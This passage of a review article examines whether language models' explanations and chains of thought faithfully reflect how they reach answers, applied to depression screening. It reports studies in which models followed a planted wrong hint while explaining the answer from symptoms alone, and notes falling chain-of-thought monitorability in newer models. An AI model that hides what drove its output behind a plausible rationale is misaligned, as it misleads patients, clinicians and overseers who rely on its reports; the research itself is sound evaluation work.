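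The same problem affects what the researchers call the correctness paradox. Cited concepts passed the test 21% of the time when the model's answer was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many right answers through shortcuts and then rationalize them. That may happen, but uncertainty could also explain the difference. Models tend to be less certain about the questions they get wrong, so deleting any part of the text is more likely to change their answers. Easy questions may also contain more clues than the model needs, so removing one may not change its answer. Consistent with this, the share of concepts that passed was lower when a model's answers agreed more closely across the ten runs.

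### Following a hint without mentioning it

The hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues gives much stronger evidence. They used the same 100 exam questions and added one line, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." The hint was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The models had to explain their reasoning in two to four sentences and then answer.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
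|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned using the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The researchers used a program to search the explanations for phrases that mentioned the hint, such as "based on the hint". In a sample they checked, its results all matched human judgments. The program could still have missed subtle references, so they describe the figures in the last row as lower bounds. They say that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini "almost never" mentioned the hints.

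Joint causes can't explain these results. Without a hint, the models chose a wrong answer only 9% to 13% of the time, but when a hint named a specific wrong answer, they chose that answer in about three-quarters of cases or more. The medical facts in the question hadn't changed, and they had previously led the model to a different answer. An explanation that derives the new answer from those facts alone therefore omits the hint, which caused the change.

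Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of the 100 cases with a wrong hint, and followed it in 41 of those 51. It followed the hint in 39 of the other 49 cases, so it was no less likely to follow a hint it mentioned. Mentioning the hint could still help readers, who would know to check where the answer came from. But they couldn't rely on the explanation to mention it, because nearly half the explanations left it out when Claude followed a wrong hint.

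Claude never mentioned the hint in the 100 cases where it was right. Its answers all matched the hint, but most would have been right without it. The hint changed 11 answers, and those are the only cases where not mentioning it clearly hid its influence.

Following a hint isn't obviously wrong. The hint came from the user and stated the answer as a fact, and developers train these models to do what users want. Afolabi and colleagues call the compliance perhaps unsurprising. Whether the models should have resisted the hint is a question about their judgment. The problem for faithfulness is that the explanations presented the answer as a conclusion from the patient's symptoms and test results.

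A screening prompt could easily contain a similar cue. For example, the software might add "previous screen: positive" to a patient's message, and the model might return "depression: yes" with an explanation about poor sleep and hopelessness. The worker would think two screens had independently agreed, when the model might only have copied the earlier result. An explanation that mentioned that result would prevent this mistake. Nobody seems to have tested how often models in screening copy an earlier result without mentioning it, and such a note is a less direct cue than a line that states the correct answer.

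### When the cue made little difference

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a cue like one of Turpin's. They showed the models three solved questions in which the right answer was always B, then a new question whose right answer was not B. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and accuracy was 1 to 10 points higher than with ordinary examples. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers.

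An explanation should leave out a cue that had no effect, so this omission isn't evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers suggest that newer models may be less susceptible to such patterns, or that the exam questions were easy enough that the models could ignore the patterns.

After three examples with the answer B, though, Gemini got 80% of the questions right when the answer was B again and 97% when it wasn't. A model that had started to avoid B would produce this pattern. Afolabi and colleagues looked for a bias towards B, and their conclusion that the answer's position had minimal influence may be too strong for Gemini.

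### Ratings by doctors and lay people

In the last of their four experiments, Afolabi and colleagues had the three models answer 30 health questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.0 for medical accuracy, compared with 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini, and considered its answers the least likely to do harm. The lay people trusted all three models about equally, with averages between 3.8 and 4.0. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when the physicians had rated them as more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). Their trust in ChatGPT-5's answers was almost unrelated to the physicians' accuracy ratings (0.03), and they found its more accurate answers harder to understand.

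Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians had no way to assess it. The prompt specified concise answers, not the model's reasons, and the physicians could only judge whether the advice was logical, accurate, complete and safe. Their agreement was moderate, and the specialties listed for them (general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics) don't include psychiatry. The ratings do suggest that patients may not notice when one model's medical advice is worse than another's.

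### No such test on mental health text

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested explanations for mental health labels by removing stated reasons or adding hints. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed ways of evaluating clinical reasoning in general and called faithfulness the weakest area. It identified only one study that removed stated reasons in a clinical setting, and that study used multiple-choice questions. The review doesn't claim to be exhaustive, and a broader count would include the work of Matton, McMillan and Bolla, but those studies all used multiple-choice exam questions too.

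Research on depression has instead compared explanations with experts' judgment, as Bolegave and Bhattacharya did. *ReDSM5* (2025), a collection of Reddit posts with expert annotations, comes with a test that scores a model's explanations separately from its labels, partly by their similarity to the experts' explanations. In *Generating Medically-Informed Explanations for Depression Detection using LLMs* (2025), three annotators with a background in psychology rated explanations for 100 posts that the model had correctly flagged. They gave high marks for relevance, completeness and medical accuracy. None of these evaluations tested whether changing a post would change its label.

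The closest result in mental health is probably from the early ChatGPT study, where the wording of the question affected the labels. The study didn't check whether the explanations ever mentioned the wording.

A proper test would not be hard to run. MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM are free to download, and datasets of labeled posts exist. Researchers could take several hundred posts, including some that the model wrongly flags and some that it fails to flag. They could delete the cited sentences from each post, separately and together, and then add a forum name or an earlier screening result to the unedited post. Until someone does this, a service has no direct evidence that the symptoms cited in these explanations produced the flags.

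## Changing the facts of the case

MentaLLaMA writes its label before its explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the label. Many newer models work the other way round, writing a chain of thought first and answering afterwards. The probability of a response is then

P(chain, label | post) = P(chain | post) × P(label | post, chain)

The chain now appears in the second factor, so it can influence the label, but the post appears there too. A model could generate a page of reasoning and then output the same label, "depression: yes", that it would have output from the post alone. Only an experiment can show whether the chain affected the label.

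### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight general sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

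In one question, 30% of people own a TV, 24% of those people own at least four, and the model has to find the share of all people who own at least four. It correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its chain of thought. The model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the chain clearly affected its answer in this case.

On algebra problems like this one, the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model could answer 82% to 96% of those questions without a chain. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters relied on its chain more than the large one did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model often knows the answer before it starts writing. They also point out that reasoning written after the answer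 is settled can still be accurate, and that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

Jia and Mu (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took reasoning chains that had led to a right answer, corrupted one step, and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, then gave a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology questions and 53.7% on a set called "global facts". In general, a corrupted step led to wrong answers more often in subjects that were harder for the model.

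These were exam questions, but screening probably has easy and hard cases too. A model hardly needs to reason to label a post like "my depression is back and I can't get out of bed", but it might need to for a message from an exhausted new parent. If so, the chain would influence the label most in ambiguous cases. Those are the cases where a reviewer most needs the chain, but also where a mistake in it would be most likely to carry over into the label.

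### An audit of medical reasoning

These tests edit the reasoning but not the question, so they can't show whether the reasoning changes to reflect new facts in a case. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), who are not the EviDial team, tests edits to both. The researchers collected about 364,000 responses from 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. Some edits reversed the severity of a condition, for example from "mild" to "severe". Others negated a finding, so that "reports fever" became "does not report fever", or changed the patient's age or sex.

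In their opening example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. It reasoned about that illness and chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", it still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Acetazolamide may be the best of the four options in both cases, but the second chain of reasoning discusses an illness that is no longer in the question.

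Xu and colleagues measure this with the chain-decoupling rate, the share of edits that are not reflected in the chain and do not change the answer. Their program counted an edit as reflected if the new chain contained the new word, such as "chronic". For negations, it looked for any phrase like "does not" or "denies". Across 10,615 edits on the 11 models with available chains, the rate was 72.9%.

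### Four possible outcomes

Here is an invented message to a clinic:

> I've felt like this for two years. I hardly sleep and nothing seems worth doing. I don't want to die.

The model reasons about it and answers "depression: yes". A researcher then changes "two years" to "two days" and runs the model again. The table lists the possible outcomes and the share of edits in the audit that led to each. Those shares come from medical exam questions, so they don't predict how often each outcome would occur in screening.

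| Outcome | Possible response to the edited message | Share in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chain registers the edit, label stays | "Two days is short, but the loss of interest is marked. Yes." | 7.6% |
| Chain registers the edit, label changes | "Two days of low mood is too short. No." | 2.9% |
| Chain misses the edit, label stays | "The writer describes a long-standing low mood. Yes." | 72.9% |
| Chain misses the edit, label changes | "The writer sounds tired but not depressed. No." | 16.6% |

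Either of the first two responses would be useful to the worker who sorts the flags, because she can see that the model took the duration into account, even if she disagrees with the label. With the third, she would call someone about a long-standing problem and find out that they had only slept badly since Tuesday. In the fourth, the duration changed the label, but the chain gives a different reason, much like the explanations that left out a hint. This outcome may be the most misleading of the four, but the decoupling rate doesn't count it.

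Suppose the researcher instead changes "I don't want to die" to "I want to die". The label should probably stay "yes", so the label reveals little about whether the model processed the new sentence. But the worker needs the explanation to mention that sentence so that she calls this person first.

A chain that reflects an edit may also be unfaithful. It could mention the two days even if the label depended entirely on the name of a forum.

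### The two outliers

Nine of the 11 models had decoupling rates between 68% and 96%. The exceptions were Meditron-7B, a medical model, at 26%, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, at 51%.

Both models had lower rates mostly because they had the fourth outcome instead. Meditron changed its answer without registering the edit 52.5% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 35.8% of the time. Counting the third and fourth outcomes together, Meditron's chains missed 78% of the edits and DeepSeek's missed 87%, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 and 90% for all the models combined.

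Meditron's answers were also unstable, and 67% of them changed when the researchers replaced words in its chain with synonyms. It got only 24% of the questions right, about what guessing would achieve. At the other extreme, BioMistral-7B had a decoupling rate of 96%, partly because its chains were too short to mention much. It's hard to compare models by the decoupling rate alone, so a service that runs this test should look at all four outcomes.

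### Was the edit worth mentioning?

An unchanged answer is often correct. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, including some they found ambiguous, neither thought the edit had clearly made a different answer right. The decoupling rate therefore counts an unchanged answer only if the chain also misses the edit. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should reflect a clinically meaningful change even if the answer stays the same.

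That reply works only if the changed fact deserves a mention. Roughly 60% of the edits changed only age or sex, judging by the paper's figures on how often each type of edit could be applied. A doctor explaining why a rash looks like measles might reasonably leave out the patient's sex. The decoupling rate counts such an omission the same as a chain that repeats the old fact, as in the mountain sickness example, even though only the repetition misdescribes the patient. The 72.9% would be more informative if the researchers had separated these cases. Some edits also produced odd text, and the stricter of the two clinicians judged 27% of them invalid.

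Word matching can also miss paraphrases, such as "a longer course of illness" for "chronic". The researchers therefore had a language model judge whether each chain's reasoning used the edit, and the overall rate was 74.3%. On 122 chains that one researcher had labeled by hand, the judge's agreement with the labels was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the word-matching program. Rates for individual models changed by up to 9 points, but the overall result doesn't seem to depend on word matching. The judge's ratings can't show whether a fact was worth mentioning, though.

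A bigger gap for screening is that the audit hardly tested changes to duration. Edits such as "two weeks" to "two years" were possible in only about 1% of the exam questions, and the researchers classified them as leaving the clinical content intact. But a diagnosis of major depression requires symptoms to last at least two weeks.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) looks at a model's reasoning about posts on well-being, which is closer to screening. In one recurring pattern, the model based its severity rating on a few emotional phrases, such as "lost all hope", and gave less weight to whether the writer was coping, was functioning badly, or had got over the problem. A model that reasons like this might give the message to the clinic the same rating whether it said two days or two years. But in another pattern, the model's reasoning depended on when the distress had occurred, so it doesn't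 always ignore time. Someone would have to change the dates to find out how much they affect the rating.

### Does the chain affect the answer at all?

Xu and colleagues support their conclusion with two more tests, which don't depend on what the chain mentions. First, they corrupted the chains by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers, or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 points for 12 of the 14 models, and the median change was about zero. Second, they compared nine of the models with and without a chain, and the median model was 0.4 points less accurate with one.

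The researchers conclude that the chains are largely "decorative", meaning that the chains don't drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling them unfaithful, and they accept that a decorative chain could still help a reader check an answer.

Even so, the two tests don't fully support it, because accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. When the researchers cut chains short, Mistral-7B changed 30% of its answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Part of this was instability, since Mistral also changed 15% of its answers when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence. But Qwen2.5-14B changed 17% of its answers when they cut its chain and only 1% when they added the sentence, so the missing steps evidently mattered for some questions.

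Comparing accuracy with and without a chain has a similar problem, because a chain can influence answers without improving them. Llama 3.1 was 12 points less accurate when it wrote a chain than when it answered directly, so the chain very likely influenced its answers. Lanham and colleagues had already found that how much a model relies on its chain has little to do with how much the chain improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet the model relied on it more than it did on any other set except algebra.

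So the audit is good evidence that chains often fail to reflect a change in the facts and that they didn't make these models more accurate. It is weaker evidence that the answers didn't depend on the chains.

Dropping the chain of thought may make so little difference partly because models can do a lot without it. Gould and Ward (2026) estimate in *Think Fast* that GPT-5.5, without writing any reasoning, succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person just over three minutes. In less time than that, most people could read a short post and decide whether the writer sounds depressed.

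### Larger models and hidden chains

Most of the models in the audit are small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The exceptions are three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all released by 2025. The researchers had stored only the answers from these three and not the chains, so they couldn't calculate a decoupling rate for them. The commercial models changed 5% to 10% of their answers after edits that altered the evidence. This rate is consistent with decoupling, but also with careful reasoning about edits that rarely called for a new answer.

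Newer models may not be easier to audit. AI developers monitor chains of thought to catch harmful behavior, and they call a model monitorable if a reader or another model can detect such behavior from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind describes the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it says the chain of thought is still legible. Detecting sabotage and explaining a depression label are different tasks, but both require a chain that reflects how the model reached its output.

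Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw chains, but they acknowledge that developers have reasons to refuse, such as the risk that competitors would use the chains to train their own models. A screening service that buys access to a commercial model may therefore be unable to audit it this way.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

The man who asked on r/depression how to support his brother might want to know what change to his post would avoid a flag. A language model can easily suggest one, and researchers can check the suggestion by making the change and running the model again.

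In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) did this with six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and then had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make another, specified option correct. In one successful attempt, the patient weighed 50 kg and needed 1,500 units of heparin. The medical model MedGemma doubled his weight, and its answer changed to 3,000 units, as required.

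Only 228 of the 900 attempts worked. MedGemma succeeded 63% of the time, and none of the other models did better than about 25%. In more than half of the failures, the model made a change that was apparently meant to alter its answer, then gave the same answer as before. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

The task was harder than the man's question would be, because the researchers always picked the first alternative option as the target, and a small change can't always make that option correct. Turning a "yes" into a "no" should be easier. But the result is still a reason to check a model's claims about its own behavior before passing them on to anyone who wants to contest a flag.

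Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to each question. Answers changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. These changes aren't clear evidence of demographic bias, partly because some of the edited questions made no sense. When the program couldn't find an age in the original question, it used 45, which produced openings such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The same six models' answers had also varied at random in repeated runs by Bolla and colleagues, so many of the answers might have changed without any mention of race or sex.

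*HALF* (2025) describes a cleaner version of this test for mental health posts. A language model first removes clues to the writer's gender, ethnicity and age. The researchers then create 18 versions of each post with different combinations of these traits and check whether the tested model's prediction changes. If they also saved an explanation for each version, they could check whether the explanations ever cite these traits as a reason when the prediction changes.

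## Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation that omits a hint or misses an edit can still contain something true about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that generated explanations contain information about the models that produce them.

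### How the test works

The model under test, called the reference model, receives a short description of a person, such as a man in his forties with non-anginal chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. The model predicts whether the person has heart disease and explains its answer.

The researchers then take a second patient, called the counterfactual, from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age. Using existing records avoids creating impossible people, which can happen when editing one fact at a time. For example, changing only a patient's age could produce a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

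Another language model, the predictor, gets both descriptions and the reference model's answer to the first. It predicts the reference model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The reference model then answers the second description, and a prediction is correct if it matches that answer.

The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation).

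The denominator is the most that explanations could raise accuracy. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction right, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions less accurate. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations matters because the predictor can easily guess many answers from the first answer alone.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models with five predictors, using 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are about physical health (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). The others are about employees who might quit, income, bank marketing, and whom a self-driving car should hit. None is about mental health. Apart from the car dilemmas, the case descriptions are templates filled in with 8 to 13 features, so they resemble a form more than a Reddit post.

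### What the explanations added

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. This table shows six of them, with all figures in percent.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 33.8 |
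| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

The explanations removed at most about a third of the predictors' errors. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more useful than the raw chain of thought, although the chain was about five times as long. This is encouraging for services that can't see a commercial model's chain of thought.

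The gain ranged from 43% on the diabetes dataset to 6% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made the predictions worse. Two models with an NSG of about 35% on the main datasets scored 9% and 3% on written questions about social stereotypes. A screener that processes people's own writing might score anywhere in this range, or outside it.

An explanation can also make a model predictable without making it right. No model was right about more than 61% of the heart patients.

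### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Any sensible commentary on a case might help a predictor, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family (such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5) that had given the same answer.

In one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first woman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. The second woman had a higher degree and had been in her job for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer for her and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors got both models' answers about the second woman right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped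 the explanations.

On average, the difference was much smaller. The GPT-5 models had an NSG of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Across the five model families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and was statistically reliable in each. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

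They may be right, but other models' explanations provided roughly 90% of the gain. Perhaps the models use similar criteria, so that one model's reasons are often true of another. Or perhaps much of the benefit comes from general commentary. Without explanations, all five predictors overestimated how often the answer would change, and a confident argument for the original answer could correct that error even if it misdescribed the model's criteria. A depression screener could therefore get a good part of its NSG by explaining why someone might seem depressed rather than why it flagged them.

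### How far to trust the predictors

The gain also depends on the predictor. The strongest of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, improved from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%), while the weakest improved from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%). Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Explanations from GPT-4 also helped human predictors, which matters for screening because the reader there is a person.

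The predictors were less impressive in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models predict the labels of text classifiers on tasks such as recognizing emotions or sorting film reviews. On several datasets, the predictors matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without explanations or examples, even though the researchers had chosen test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Explanations added little. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors were mostly doing the classification task themselves.

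Their study used a different protocol, and NSG subtracts whatever a predictor can achieve this way. But a predictor that ignores explanations would make good explanations look useless, so NSG could be too low as well as too high. Mayne and colleagues told their predictors to simulate the reference model instead of giving their own opinion, and *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which has adopted NSG, does the same. These instructions may not prevent the problem, since agreement with the classifier generally fell when Poché and colleagues added a similar one.

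Results for free-form medical advice are also weaker. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had people check whether GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of one output correctly indicated what the model would write in a similar case. In news summaries, 81% to 89% of the expected elements appeared, compared with 51% to 59% in answers to patients' questions. The medical test had only 52 usable cases and no comparison without explanations. Still, patients' questions resemble a message to a clinic more than a list of 13 features does.

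### When the explanation misleads

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors read it and then wrongly predict the model's answer in the second case. This happened in 15% of pairs for the smallest Qwen model and in about 6% to 9% for the commercial models. The count doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so it probably includes some answers nobody could have predicted.

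Some of these explanations cited a feature that didn't determine the answer. In one car dilemma, staying on course would kill four men in the car, and swerving would kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to stay on course, and both gave the reason that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The swap should have been irrelevant to the stated principle, but both new answers contradicted it.

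Other explanations left out a feature that did matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. In its explanation, the model called her occupation the dominant factor and discussed the gender pay gap, but didn't mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education, hours and age group, it predicted that she earned less. Race and marital status changed together, so we can't tell from this example which one mattered, and the model answered each case only once.

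Over the whole income dataset, a highly misleading explanation was 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely (the paper gives both figures) when the two people differed in education. Differences in race, sex and age were not especially likely to cause misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, and were not hiding social bias. In a depression screener, sleep or hopelessness would then be a more likely source of misleading explanations than the patient's race, although nobody has checked.

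### What would have changed the answer?

The man with the brother wants to know what change to his post would have avoided the flag, which is a more specific question than the predictors had. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models this kind of question in an earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. Again, none of the tasks involved mental health.

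The researchers simplified each task to between two and four features and ran the model on every possible combination. They therefore knew exactly where its answer changed. For each case, the model had to edit the features so that it would have given the opposite answer. An edit is valid if the model really does give the opposite answer when it sees the edited case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have worked. The excess distance is

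excess distance = size of the model's edit − size of the smallest edit that works,

where the size is the average change in the features, each as a share of its full range.

When the prompt didn't mention minimality, the edits were usually valid but far too large. OpenAI's o3 produced edits that were 100% valid on all three tasks, but their excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it often chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. In screening, this would be like telling the man that the model wouldn't have flagged a post about how happy he was, which is probably true but doesn't help him understand what caused the flag.

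The models then had to make the smallest edit that would change their prediction. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%, because most edits were now too small to change it. Across all models and tasks, the models found a smallest working edit 15% of the time, up from 3%. This version of the answer is worse for the man, since he might remove one sentence on the model's advice and get flagged again.

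Random variation doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed edits failed every time. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, because o3 could compare distances perfectly. None of the 30 sampled chains of thought from a DeepSeek model included an attempt to predict its own answer to the edited case. Instructing the model to make that prediction raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

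These results are compatible with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model can correctly explain that blood pressure raised the risk, which helps a predictor when the next patient's pressure is much lower. It is harder to identify how far the pressure would have to fall to change the model's output, and the 2025 study suggests that models mostly can't do this.

Anyone who checks such a claim should also start a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had models revise math problems to produce a chosen answer. When a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model solved its revised problems from scratch, it never got the chosen answer. With the earlier exchange still in its context, it got that answer 86% of the time. If a reviewer asks the screener to confirm its own claim in the same chat, a "yes" might therefore be very weak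 evidence for the claim.

### The case for useful arguments

In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call models' explanations of themselves "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, because it generates the explanation the same way as any other text. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to please users and to justify their mistakes fluently.

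The claim about access seems too strong. If it were simply true, it would be hard to explain why models' own explanations predicted them better than other models' explanations did. The advantage is small, though, and might come from training that shaped a model's answers and explanations together, without any self-inspection. Because adding explanations to the prompt can change a screener's answers, a service that has validated the screener on labels alone should validate it again after adding explanations.

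Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the existing tests of faithfulness. Building on Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue that many tests assume that similar inputs lead to similar answers unless the reasoning differs, and that each part of the input contributes independently. Language models break these assumptions. They can give different answers to the same prompt, or change an answer because of a missing comma. They can also use general knowledge to give the same answer after researchers delete the relevant words. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend repeating runs and separately measuring how sensitive the model is to wording.

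In a footnote, the researchers set aside prediction tests like NSG because they consider these tests rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. NSG avoids some of the objections, since it uses existing cases and lets several features change together. Random variation can still affect it, but Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate how much. A perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. Both scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

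Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to have "actionability", meaning that they help people make better decisions and act on them. A language model could translate the output of a tool like LIME into plain language. It could also give a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to her, or several models could generate arguments for different sides. A screening worker might see a passage about not eating next to one about a newborn at home, with no label. She could check both against the message without knowing anything about the model.

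The paper also insists that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is hard to reconcile with its advice to treat explanations as arguments and not as accounts of the model's reasoning. Whether it is safe to act on an unfaithful explanation probably depends on the action. If the explanation mentions that someone has stopped eating, that can be a good reason to call them, even if it isn't why the model flagged them. But an unfaithful explanation is not a good reason to use the screener in a new clinic.

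### From the average to one person

In a hypothetical test, a developer runs a depression screener on 1,000 pairs of messages. In 900 pairs, the messages differ in what the writer says about mood, sleep or appetite. In the other 100, only the name of the forum differs.

| Pairs | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 700 | 790 | 30% |
| 900 that differ in symptoms | 640 | 760 | 46% |
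| 100 that differ in the forum's name | 60 | 30 | −75% |

For all the pairs together, the calculation is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which would be a good result by the published study's standards. But the explanations cite only symptoms, so the predictor tends to miss label changes caused by the forum's name. The developer would see the −75% only if she already suspected the forum's name and scored those pairs separately.

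Even the 46% is a net figure. The explanations might have corrected 150 wrong predictions and made 30 correct ones wrong, or corrected 120 and made none wrong. NSG is the same either way, but in the first case the people behind those 30 pairs would have misleading explanations that no one could identify from the wording.

The average may also include many people whose explanations the worker will never read. In the earlier example, a service screened 1,000 people and flagged 200. If the developer calculates NSG for everyone, 80% of the explanations are for people who weren't flagged. Explanations of wrong flags, which made up 140 of the 200, could be much less predictive than the rest.

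Doctors rely on averages, such as the PHQ-9's sensitivity, when they use a questionnaire to decide whom to interview. A high NSG could help the supervisor in a similar way, since she wants to know how the screener usually behaves and can test what she learns on new messages.

The man with the brother needs an explanation that is right about his own case. "The model flagged you because you described hopelessness" is a claim about one post, and it can be false even if the screener's explanations are right about most posts. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG is an average-case measure and may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

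To check the claim, the service would have to change parts of his post and run the screener again. This experiment would take little effort, and if the label changed only with the forum's name, the service could tell him so. But he would then be relying on the experiment's results rather than the explanation the model wrote.

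## Systems that score each symptom

The service had to edit the post by the man with the brother and run the screener again to tell him why it had flagged him. A system that calculates the label from parts people can read, as a PHQ-9 total is calculated from nine answers, could have avoided some of this work.

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explaining black boxes, instead of designing interpretable models from the start, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. If an explanation matched a screening model in every case, the service could use the explanation as its rule and drop the model. If it matches only in most cases, some people get a false account of their result. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people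 who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate or can't handle free text at all. A patient who fills in the PHQ-9 turns her own experience into numbers, but with a post, software has to do that. A list of phrases such as "can't sleep" is easy to read, but it would miss "I was staring at the ceiling until four again". Many developers therefore compromise by using a system in which an opaque model scores each symptom from the text and a simple rule combines the scores.

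### Nine scores and a sum

In an invented example, someone writes to a clinic, "I've felt like this for two years. I hardly sleep and nothing seems worth doing. I don't want to die." A language model scores the nine PHQ-9 items, quoting a passage for each score where it can, and ordinary code adds up the scores.

| Item | Score | Quoted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 | "nothing seems worth doing" |
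| Low mood | 2 | "I've felt like this for two years" |
| Sleep | 3 | "I hardly sleep" |
| Tiredness | 2 | none |
| Appetite | 0 | none |
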